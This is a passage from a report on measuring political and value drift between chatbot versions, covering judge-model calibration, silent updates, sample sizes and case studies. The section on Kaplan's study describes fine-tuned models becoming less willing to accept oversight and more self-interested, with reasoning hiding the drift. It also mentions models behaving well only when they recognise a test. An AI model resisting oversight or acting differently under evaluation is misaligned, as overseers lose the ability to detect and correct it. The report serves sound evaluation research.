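Refitting doesn't help if the list of labels is out of date. Anthropic's 339 values derive from a list Huang and colleagues compiled from conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 models. A value that first appears in a later model isn't on the list, so it can't affect any axis.

Longer replies can also shift the positions, because the labels record only whether a value is present, and a 600-word reply has more room for any given value than a 200-word one. Length isn't among the controls Anthropic lists, so if Opus 4.7 writes longer replies than the other models, that could explain part of its lean towards depth. Auditors shouldn't simply remove the effect of length, because it is part of how a model behaves, but comparing replies of similar length would show how much of the difference remains.

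### Judge models: pin the version and score the same texts again

A judge model keeps its scale only if its version, prompt and settings stay fixed. Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that such a judge needn't be perfect, because any bias that is the same before and after a change in the tested model cancels out, unless the judge cannot detect any part of the change.

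A judge's bias that depends on the style of the text doesn't cancel between model versions if the style changes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that stronger judges were less biased by answer length, but still biased. Suppose a judge rating political position scores a reply 0.05 closer to the centre for every extra 100 words of explanation. A new version that writes 200 more words of explanation will then score 0.10 closer to the centre, even if its politics haven't changed.

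An auditor will eventually have to switch to a different judge model. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade student essays. Scores shifted in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same 977 Brazilian essays an average of 133 points lower, out of 1,000, than Sonnet 4.5 had. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen scores fall steeply even if its students' writing had not changed.

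To catch such shifts, the auditor keeps a fixed set of anchor texts and rescores them at every audit. If their scores move by more than the judge's normal variation, the judge has changed. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest, of 19 points, needed about 100. Calibrating each judge on 100 essays with human scores removed the 133-point decline on average, although a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points in either direction. Anchor texts for a political audit should cover the left, the right and the centre on every major topic, since a new judge may differ from the old one on only some of them.

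Adding a constant to the new scores doesn't always put them on the old scale. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new judges on machine-learning research proposals. Google's Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a specific justification for each.

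Zhang and Yang recommend first testing a new judge on anchor texts, with about 200 calls. If only the level of the scores has shifted, the auditor can recalibrate. If the texts rank in a different order, the auditor should rescore the old material with the new judge or keep the old judge. If the new judge gives nearly every text the same score, it is unusable for that task. For political text, rescoring all the old replies is safest whatever the test shows, but this requires having kept the replies and not just their scores.

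Even a downloaded judge with open weights must eventually be replaced, because it may misread replies about politicians or conflicts that became prominent after it was trained.

### Bridging

Bridging connects two scales through something that appears on both. In the opening example, A and B are the same in January and July, so the line through their two pairs of fitted positions converts one scale into the other:

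$$\theta_{\text{July}} = 0.38\,\theta_{\text{January}} - 0.46$$

C's July position of 1.4 corresponds to about 4.9 on the January scale. C therefore moved about 3.7 January units to the right, not 0.2.

A line always fits two bridges exactly, even if one has changed without the auditor's knowledge. With three or more, a bridge that has changed will usually lie off the line through the others.

*Estimating Party Positions across Countries and Time* (König, Marbach and Osnabrügge, 2013) used bridge observations in a model of party manifestos from 238 elections in 25 countries. Parties moved less over time in its results than in earlier estimates, which suggests that some of the movement in those estimates came from the scales.

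Auditors of chatbots can more easily put both versions on one scale from the start by having a single judge score a replay. Timoneda did the equivalent with scripted conversations for Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. Auditors can also compare versions that serve users over the same period. According to The Decoder, Anthropic sampled conversations with its three Claude models from the same two weeks, so changes in the news can't explain the differences between the models. The models' users may still have differed, unless the company assigned people to models at random.

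Errors build up if each version is linked only to the one before it. If every link has an independent standard error of 0.05, the comparison between the first and tenth versions has a standard error of $0.05\sqrt{9} = 0.15$. The auditor can avoid this by sending the original prompts to every version and comparing the replies with the first version's stored replies. The prompts will gradually become dated, so the auditor should add new ones at each audit while keeping the original core.

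### Updates without notice and models that disappear

All these remedies require the auditor to know which model wrote a reply. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviews what nine AI companies disclose about changes to their models. The name `deepseek-chat` covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Five of the companies document names tied to a snapshot (one fixed version), but only two publish a list of the snapshots their general names currently refer to. Seven of the companies also run a consumer chatbot, and none of them disclose which snapshot the chatbot uses. Researchers who collect replies from a chatbot's website can therefore date them but can't reliably tell which version wrote them.

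The product can also change while the model stays the same. Companies revise system prompts, safety filters, web search and the rules that route requests to different models. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. If 16% of requests went to a model 0.5 further right on the scale, the average position would move right by 0.08 without a new release.

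Outsiders can detect some of these changes cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a project that sent hourly requests to 189 model endpoints (the addresses through which programs reach a model) for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to the next word or word fragment. The project found undisclosed changes to be pervasive. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year.

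A change in these probabilities doesn't show that the model's politics changed, but it can prompt a full audit. Some companies don't provide the probabilities, but Sunkavalli used a method that works without them. Every judge scored the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection.

Old models eventually become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September. An outside host can give auditors a few more months to collect bridging data, though it may use different content filters or run the model at lower numerical precision. Auditors should also read the terms of service, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage outside tests.

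Researchers can still use a retired model's stored replies, but they can't give it new prompts. If a war begins after the model is retired, they can't find out what it would have written about the war, so comparisons on that issue have to start with a later version.

### Records to keep from the first measurement

Much of the material in this table is difficult or impossible to recreate later.

| Record | Why a later auditor needs it |
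|---|---|
| Every prompt and reply in full, with the time | To score old replies again with a new judge or word list |
| The model name requested, the name returned and the host | To link each reply to a version as closely as possible |
| System prompt, tools, memory, sampling and reasoning settings | To separate a change in the model from a change in how it was run |
| The judge's version, prompt, settings and raw output, plus its weights if they are open | To repeat the original scoring |
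| The anchor texts and all their past scores | To find out whether a judge has changed |
| Reference texts, word scores and weights, the value list, and the axis weights, averages and standard deviations | To place new replies on the old scale |
| Text-cleaning code, topic labels and the standard topic mix | To prepare and weight new replies in the same way |

The reasoning setting is easy to overlook, and an auditor who changes it between audits could mistake the result for drift. Kaplan trained a small model on harmful medical advice and found that the training's effect was almost invisible when the model reasoned before answering but clear when reasoning was off.

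A content hash, a code calculated from a model's files that changes if the files do, identifies a model more reliably than its name does. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate identifies its deployments by content hash and keeps old versions available. They found no equivalent at any other company or host in their sample.

Companies may not be able to keep users' conversations indefinitely, so part of every audit should use prompts from people who have agreed to long-term storage. The auditor should also collect two separate batches of replies from the first version before it is retired. Comparing the estimates from the two batches shows how much the estimate varies when the model hasn't changed.

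## Testing for drift between versions

Two batches of replies from the same chatbot usually get different average scores, so a gap between versions is weak evidence of drift by itself. In a drift test, an auditor checks whether the gap is larger than an unchanged model would produce. The auditor has to make most of the decisions before anyone scores the new version, because the choice of judge model, topic mix or treatment of refusals can change the result.

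### The quantity and the null test

Drift is a change in position with the topic composition held fixed. If $s_{1k}$ and $s_{2k}$ are the old and new versions' average positions on topic $k$, and $w^*_k$ is that topic's share in the standard mix, then

$$D = \sum_k w^*_k\,(s_{2k} - s_{1k})$$

Drift can be measured between the two snapshots of Grokipedia for the politicians who appear in both. In WildChat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered different prompts, so the gap between them can't be treated as drift. The auditor should write down the scale, the judge and the smallest drift that would matter, along with the topics and weights, and should plan to report the refusal rate separately.

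The auditor then runs a null test, applying the whole procedure to two samples from one unchanged version. In a replay, the auditor sends every prompt twice. With conversation logs, the auditor randomly splits the users into two halves and repeats the split many times. About 5% of the resulting 95% intervals should exclude zero. If many more do, the intervals are too narrow.

A random split can't reveal changes over time, because both halves cover the same days. A second null test should compare two different weeks of the same version. If the estimate moves by 0.05 between those weeks, the topic labels are probably missing some change in the users or the news, and a gap of 0.05 between versions is not evidence of drift.

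### Replies from the same user are not independent

Suppose an auditor scores 2,000 political replies from each version on a scale from −1 to +1, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. At the standard topic mix, the new version's mean score is 0.035 further right. If the replies were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about $0.5\sqrt{2/2000} = 0.016$. The 95% interval would run from 0.004 to 0.066, and the auditor would report drift.

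But suppose that those 2,000 replies went to 400 users, five each. Someone who asks about immigration five times will tend to get five similar replies. If $m$ is the number of replies per user and $\rho$ is the correlation between two replies to the same user, the variance of the average grows by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With a correlation of 0.25, the factor is 2 and the standard error rises to 0.022. The interval now runs from −0.009 to 0.079, which includes zero, so there is no longer evidence of drift.

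Auditors can account for the correlation without estimating it by drawing whole users at random, with replacement, recalculating $D$, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. In a replay, they draw whole prompts instead, because fifty replies to one prompt provide information only about that prompt.

### Testing many topics

A model may drift on one topic only, so auditors will want a result for each topic. With 20 independent topics and a 5% threshold, an unchanged model has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.25% here. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

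Under the 0.25% threshold, each topic needs about 1.9 times as many texts for the same chance of detecting a given drift. Naming three or four topics in advance and treating the rest as exploratory therefore requires fewer texts.

### Bounding what the test could have missed

An interval that includes zero does not show that the model stayed the same. Kaplan reports every such result with an equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. In the example, the 90% interval runs from −0.002 to 0.072, so the bound is ±0.072. If the auditor decided beforehand that a drift of 0.05 would matter, the test was too small to tell whether the model drifted that much.

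### How many texts a drift test needs

For a 5% two-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting a drift of $d$ standard deviations, each version needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

independent texts. For a drift of 0.1 this comes to about 1,570. A drift of that size is small: a random reply from the new version would be further right than a random reply from the old one about 53% of the time. The table converts the numbers into conversations, assuming that 3.5% are political, as among WildChat's American users, and that each contributes one text. The last column applies the factor of 2 for repeated users.

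| Drift to detect (standard deviations) | Independent political texts per version | All conversations per version | With repeated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 11,000 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 45,000 | 90,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 179,000 | 359,000 |

Standardising to a different topic mix raises these numbers further. For a model with only ninety political conversations, about as many as Claude-2 has in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a comparison could detect drift only if it were 0.4 standard deviations or more.

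A replay needs less text because it compares the two versions on the same prompts. If the two versions' scores for the same prompt correlate at $r$, the number of prompts needed is $1-r$ times the figure in the second column. At a correlation of 0.5, 785 prompts are enough to detect a drift of 0.1, which is fewer than the 1,019 political conversations that Aldahoul and colleagues took from WildChat.

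Detecting changes in rare behavior takes far more replies. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a 0.4% misalignment rate from a 0.9% rate takes about 4,000 independent replies per model. By the same arithmetic, detecting a doubling of OpenAI's 0.01% rate of political bias would take about 235,000 replies from each version.

### Kaplan's test with drift of known strength

Kaplan's October 2026 study applies most of these steps to drift that Kaplan deliberately created. Kaplan trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers (the dose) from none to all. The models then answered three sets of questions unrelated to medicine, which tested whether they would decline extra resources or influence for themselves (self-interest), accept being stopped or modified (oversight), and refuse harmful requests.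 The self-interest and oversight sets each had 30 questions in six wordings, and a classifier labelled every answer as aligned or not.

The comparison model received the same training, but with only correct answers. Further training can itself change a model, so this comparison separates that effect from the effect of the harmful content.

For the null test, each model answered the full set of questions twice. The share of aligned answers on self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two samples, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Kaplan resampled whole questions because answers to the six wordings of a question were similar enough to increase the variance up to threefold.

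The classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the noise in the self-interest comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so more questions would improve precision more than a better classifier would. That may not hold for political slant, where judge models disagree much more often. With 30 questions, the test could detect drifts of about 3 points in the steadiest model and up to 11 in the noisiest.

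### Drift that the overall score or the reasoning hid

A political audit that reports only an overall average could miss a large change on one issue. Something similar happened in a preliminary run by Kaplan, which combined seven traits into one score. After fully harmful training, Qwen's combined score changed by only −2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4), although self-interest alone had worsened by about 18. When Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study, self-interest worsened by 12 points, a smaller change, as tends to happen when the largest of several estimated changes is measured again.

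Letting Qwen3.5-9B reason in writing before it answers made a much bigger difference. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of aligned self-interest answers.

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

At a dose of 75%, the equivalence test with reasoning on bounded the drift to within ±3 points. That bound was correct for that setting, but the same weights produced a 30-point drift with reasoning off. About 256 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, often cut off before the end, was enough to hide most of the drift.

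Kaplan considers three explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed direct answers more than reasoned ones. Reasoning may also restore the influence of the model's original safety training. Finally, reasoning moves every model's score towards the top of the scale, where scores can't differ much, but this can explain only part of a 30-point gap.

Nobody has shown that reasoning hides political drift too. If it does, a company that shortened its chatbot's reasoning to save money could change the chatbot's politics without releasing a new model.

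### What carries over to text from ordinary use

All of Kaplan's questions were elicited. Two judge models rated them 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test, but Kaplan had no real user questions for comparison. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests did not drift less than answers to the others. This is reassuring about accidental drift, but not about a model that deliberately behaves well when it recognises a test.

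The null test, the resampling and the equivalence bounds all work on deployment text. Outsiders can't retrain a deployed chatbot to shift its positions by a known amount, but they can plant rewritten replies in the corpus for the same purpose. Auditors can pair answers to the same question only in a replay. They also can't switch reasoning off in a log, because it contains only the settings that users had.

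Kaplan also found that an unmodified model's scores differed by up to 3 points between server instances. A null test run on a single server would miss this variation, so its two samples should cover the same range of servers as the audit.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

Timoneda found that the overall average changed little between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, but the treatment of different users changed a great deal. He ran the scripted abortion conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, with 50 conversations for each of five user identities. GPT-5.5 scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The first three rows of the table cover only answers that took a position.

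| User | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 9.2 (strongly liberal users) | 3.9 to 4.7, depending on the turn |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (two answers) | 0.8 |
| All users, with refusals counted as 5 | 5.10 | 4.72 |

The two releases also differed in which users they took a position with. Grok 3 rarely took one until the user had pressed twice, and then it did so mainly with liberals (56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones). Grok 4.3 took a position with 34% of strongly liberal users at the first question. By the second press, it was taking one with 62% of moderately conservative users and 32% of strongly conservative ones.

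Timoneda concludes that the newer release leans more conservative because it stopped accommodating liberals but continued to accommodate conservatives. The scores clearly show that it stopped accommodating liberals. The claim about conservatives needs some qualification, since the answers to moderate conservatives also moved towards the middle. The average probably fell because scores for liberals were lower and Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer conservatives.

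With 750 answers per release, a difference of 0.38 might well be statistically significant. But reporting only a slight move to the right would omit the main finding, that liberal users had stopped getting answers that agreed with them. A drift test should therefore compare positions and refusal rates by user group wherever users reveal their politics. A user's identity can also affect answers on other topics. Of the six systems in Timoneda's main experiment, only Grok 4.3 gave answers on gun control that followed the views the user had expressed on abortion.

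The comparison covers one topic and uses scripted users and one judge. It has no Grok 3 conversations in which the user revealed nothing. Nobody can fill these gaps, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

Other tests of Grok gave less clear results. Brookings found that it had moved right on the Political Compass since earlier testing, while Pew's typology quiz placed it on the left as an "establishment liberal". These results are compatible, since a model can move right and still be left of centre. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored releases on how consistent their sentiment and helpfulness were across opposing political prompts. Grok 3 scored 54.4%, Grok 4.1 Fast 67.5% and Grok 4.3 48.4%. Testing only Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 would have missed the rise in between.

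### Thirty days of judgements from consumer chatbots

Few audits test often enough to distinguish a lasting change from a temporary fluctuation. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, questioned five chatbot configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, through the same interfaces consumers use. The configurations were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Each time, each configuration scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 and of 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5.

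The two runs on the same day show how much scores vary without drift. For presidential actions, they differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points for Claude and Gemini and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. Vasilyev attributes this mostly to the order of the items, which changed every day but was the same for both runs of a day. Without the same-day pairs and this explanation, a reader could easily mistake the extra difference for daily drift.

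For every chatbot except Mistral, the differences grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points over the following weeks. Chatbots from different companies differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points on the same day, so for most of them, asking again a month later changed a judgement less than switching to another company's chatbot.

The exceptions came from changes in the service. Mistral moved the account to a new interface on 27 September, and from that day the chatbot's scores were closer to zero, its confidence was about one point lower on a five-point scale, and its comments were three to four times longer. On the six days when Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff, it wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less beneficial, but its scores for presidential actions barely changed.

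Claude Opus 5's scores were markedly more neutral on five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5, then returned to normal. An auditor would have found a shift between 18 September and 1 October, but not between 17 September and 1 October. Auditors should therefore sample each version on many days and treat each day as a cluster, much like a user or a prompt.

Vasilyev found the unusual Opus days by looking at the data, so it is easy to read too much into them. He therefore also compared all days before the Opus 5.5 release with all days after it, and 11 of the 12 measures still differed at the 5% level. The judgements were elicited with a single prompt for each list, so they show that a service can change while keeping the same name, but not how its ordinary political replies changed.

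### Detecting any change in the answers

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, test for a change without placing the answers on a political scale. They adapted a method by Levin and colleagues for finding out whether two services use the same system prompt. The auditor asks a fixed set of questions several times at each date and converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average embeddings for the two dates, their similarity is

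$$s = \frac{\mu_1\cdot\mu_2}{\lVert\mu_1\rVert\,\lVert\mu_2\rVert}$$

To see how low the similarity between the two dates' answers could fall by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the dates and recalculates the similarity. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a similarity as low as the real one or lower. Answers stay with their questions, so the topic mix doesn't change.

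Kröger and Barkett tried this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, with system prompts they had altered to favour a religion or a conspiracy theory. In the conspiracy prompts, they told the model not to mention its beliefs, and they asked only general political questions. Overall, the test detected 444 of 454 altered cases and raised 5 false alarms in 196 unaltered ones. The 37 altered Grok cases all used the same rewritten prompt, so they are weaker evidence than 37 different manipulations would be.

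The test is almost too sensitive, since Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt could cause a detectable change. A significant result doesn't show whether the answers changed politically or, if they did, whether they moved left or right. Each experiment also used only five questions, so the results apply to those questions and not to a model's politics in general.

Repeated testing adds false alarms. At a 5% threshold, weekly tests of an unchanged model have a 93% chance of producing at least one in a year. The method would work best as a quick check with a stricter threshold, followed by a full position estimate whenever the check indicates a possible change.

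### Changes across more releases

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three successive generations each of the open model lines Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They measured trustworthiness instead of politics, and found that the average absolute change between neighbouring generations was well above what they would expect without drift.

An average of absolute changes is positive even when nothing has changed, so it should be compared with the value expected from noise alone. *The Moving Target* reports 180 evaluations with 36,000 decisions, or 200 each. If a model passes half of 200 independent items, two runs will differ by about 4 percentage points on average. The study's null assumes independence. When models answer the same items, this probably overstates the noise and so makes the finding more convincing.

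Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, looked for responses that reinforce delusions and found differences between the chat interface and the programming interface, and between dates for nominally the same model. Kaplan adds that they tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one model name, two months apart, and that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests. According to Kaplan, Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models, but neither study states how small a change it could have detected.

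Vasilyev describes a study of political drift in which Bruno Nogueira and colleagues questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks. They found a small drift to the right, often at new releases, along with more hedging. The two trends may be connected, because if a chatbot starts on the left, more hedging moves its average towards the centre, which looks like a move to the right even if it takes no conservative positions.

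### What caused the change?

A drift test can show that the replies changed without showing whether the cause was retraining, a new system prompt, different search results or different users.

A replay of the same prompts rules out a change in the users. To separate the other causes, someone has to change one component at a time. Suppose a company replays its prompts with every combination of old and new weights and old and new system prompts, with search switched off:

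| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| New weights | −0.18 | −0.05 |

The total drift is +0.15. The new system prompt alone accounts for +0.08 and the new weights alone for +0.02. The remaining +0.05 appears only when the two are combined, so there is no single correct way to divide the total between them.

Outsiders can rarely run such an experiment, but they can sometimes rule out a cause. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chatbot, and Vasilyev found only one version for Opus 5, dated before the study began. A documented change to the prompt therefore can't explain the neutral days, although an undocumented one could. Asking about events from several years ago reduces the influence of the news, but doesn't remove it if the chatbot searches the web.

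Grok shows how hard the causes are to separate. In July 2025, Brookings recounts, Elon Musk objected to Grok's answer that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation and promised a fix by morning. The next day's version named low fertility instead. Brookings attributes Grok's political changes mainly to further training, but a change this quick could equally have come from a new system prompt. Kröger and Barkett cite an earlier incident in which a biased system prompt affected Grok 3, though they couldn't include that prompt in their tests because it never became public.

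### Who could run the test

A provider can run every part of the test because it has enough conversations to detect small drifts, can assign users to versions at random, and can swap one component at a time. But readers have to trust its choice of topics, judge and threshold. Brookings makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's and Anthropic's own evaluations of political bias, and knows of no industry-wide benchmark.

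An outside researcher can tell whether answers to fixed prompts changed if both versions are available or someone saved the old replies. Timoneda's scripts for this are public and cheap to run. Timoneda also proposes that developers publish four results for each topic with every release: how often the system answers, how that rate varies with the user's politics, how the system's position varies with the user's politics, and what its refusals convey. A researcher can also study public replies, such as Grok's on X, but cannot draw a random sample of private conversations.

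A regulator with the power to demand records could close that gap by fixing the test in advance, having the provider run it on private logs, and letting an independent team check a sample. It could also require the provider to keep old versions available for replays. It would still need the provider to run experiments to establish the cause of any drift, since logs alone can't separate the effect of new weights from that of a new system prompt released on the same day.

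US federal purchasing rules already create some demand for evidence. The executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" is meant to limit purchases of language models to those that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings' account of the order describes the qualities a model must have but mentions no duty to supply evidence from ordinary use. Such a duty would have to come from the guidance implementing the order or from individual contracts.

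An agency could require drift tests in a contract without first agreeing on where neutrality lies, because a drift test compares a model only with its predecessor. For each update, the vendor would report the null test, the estimated drift on topics named in the contract, and a bound on how much drift the test could have missed. The text tested should come from the agency's own use of the product where privacy rules allow, because the agency's system prompt, search settings and users may differ from those of the public version.
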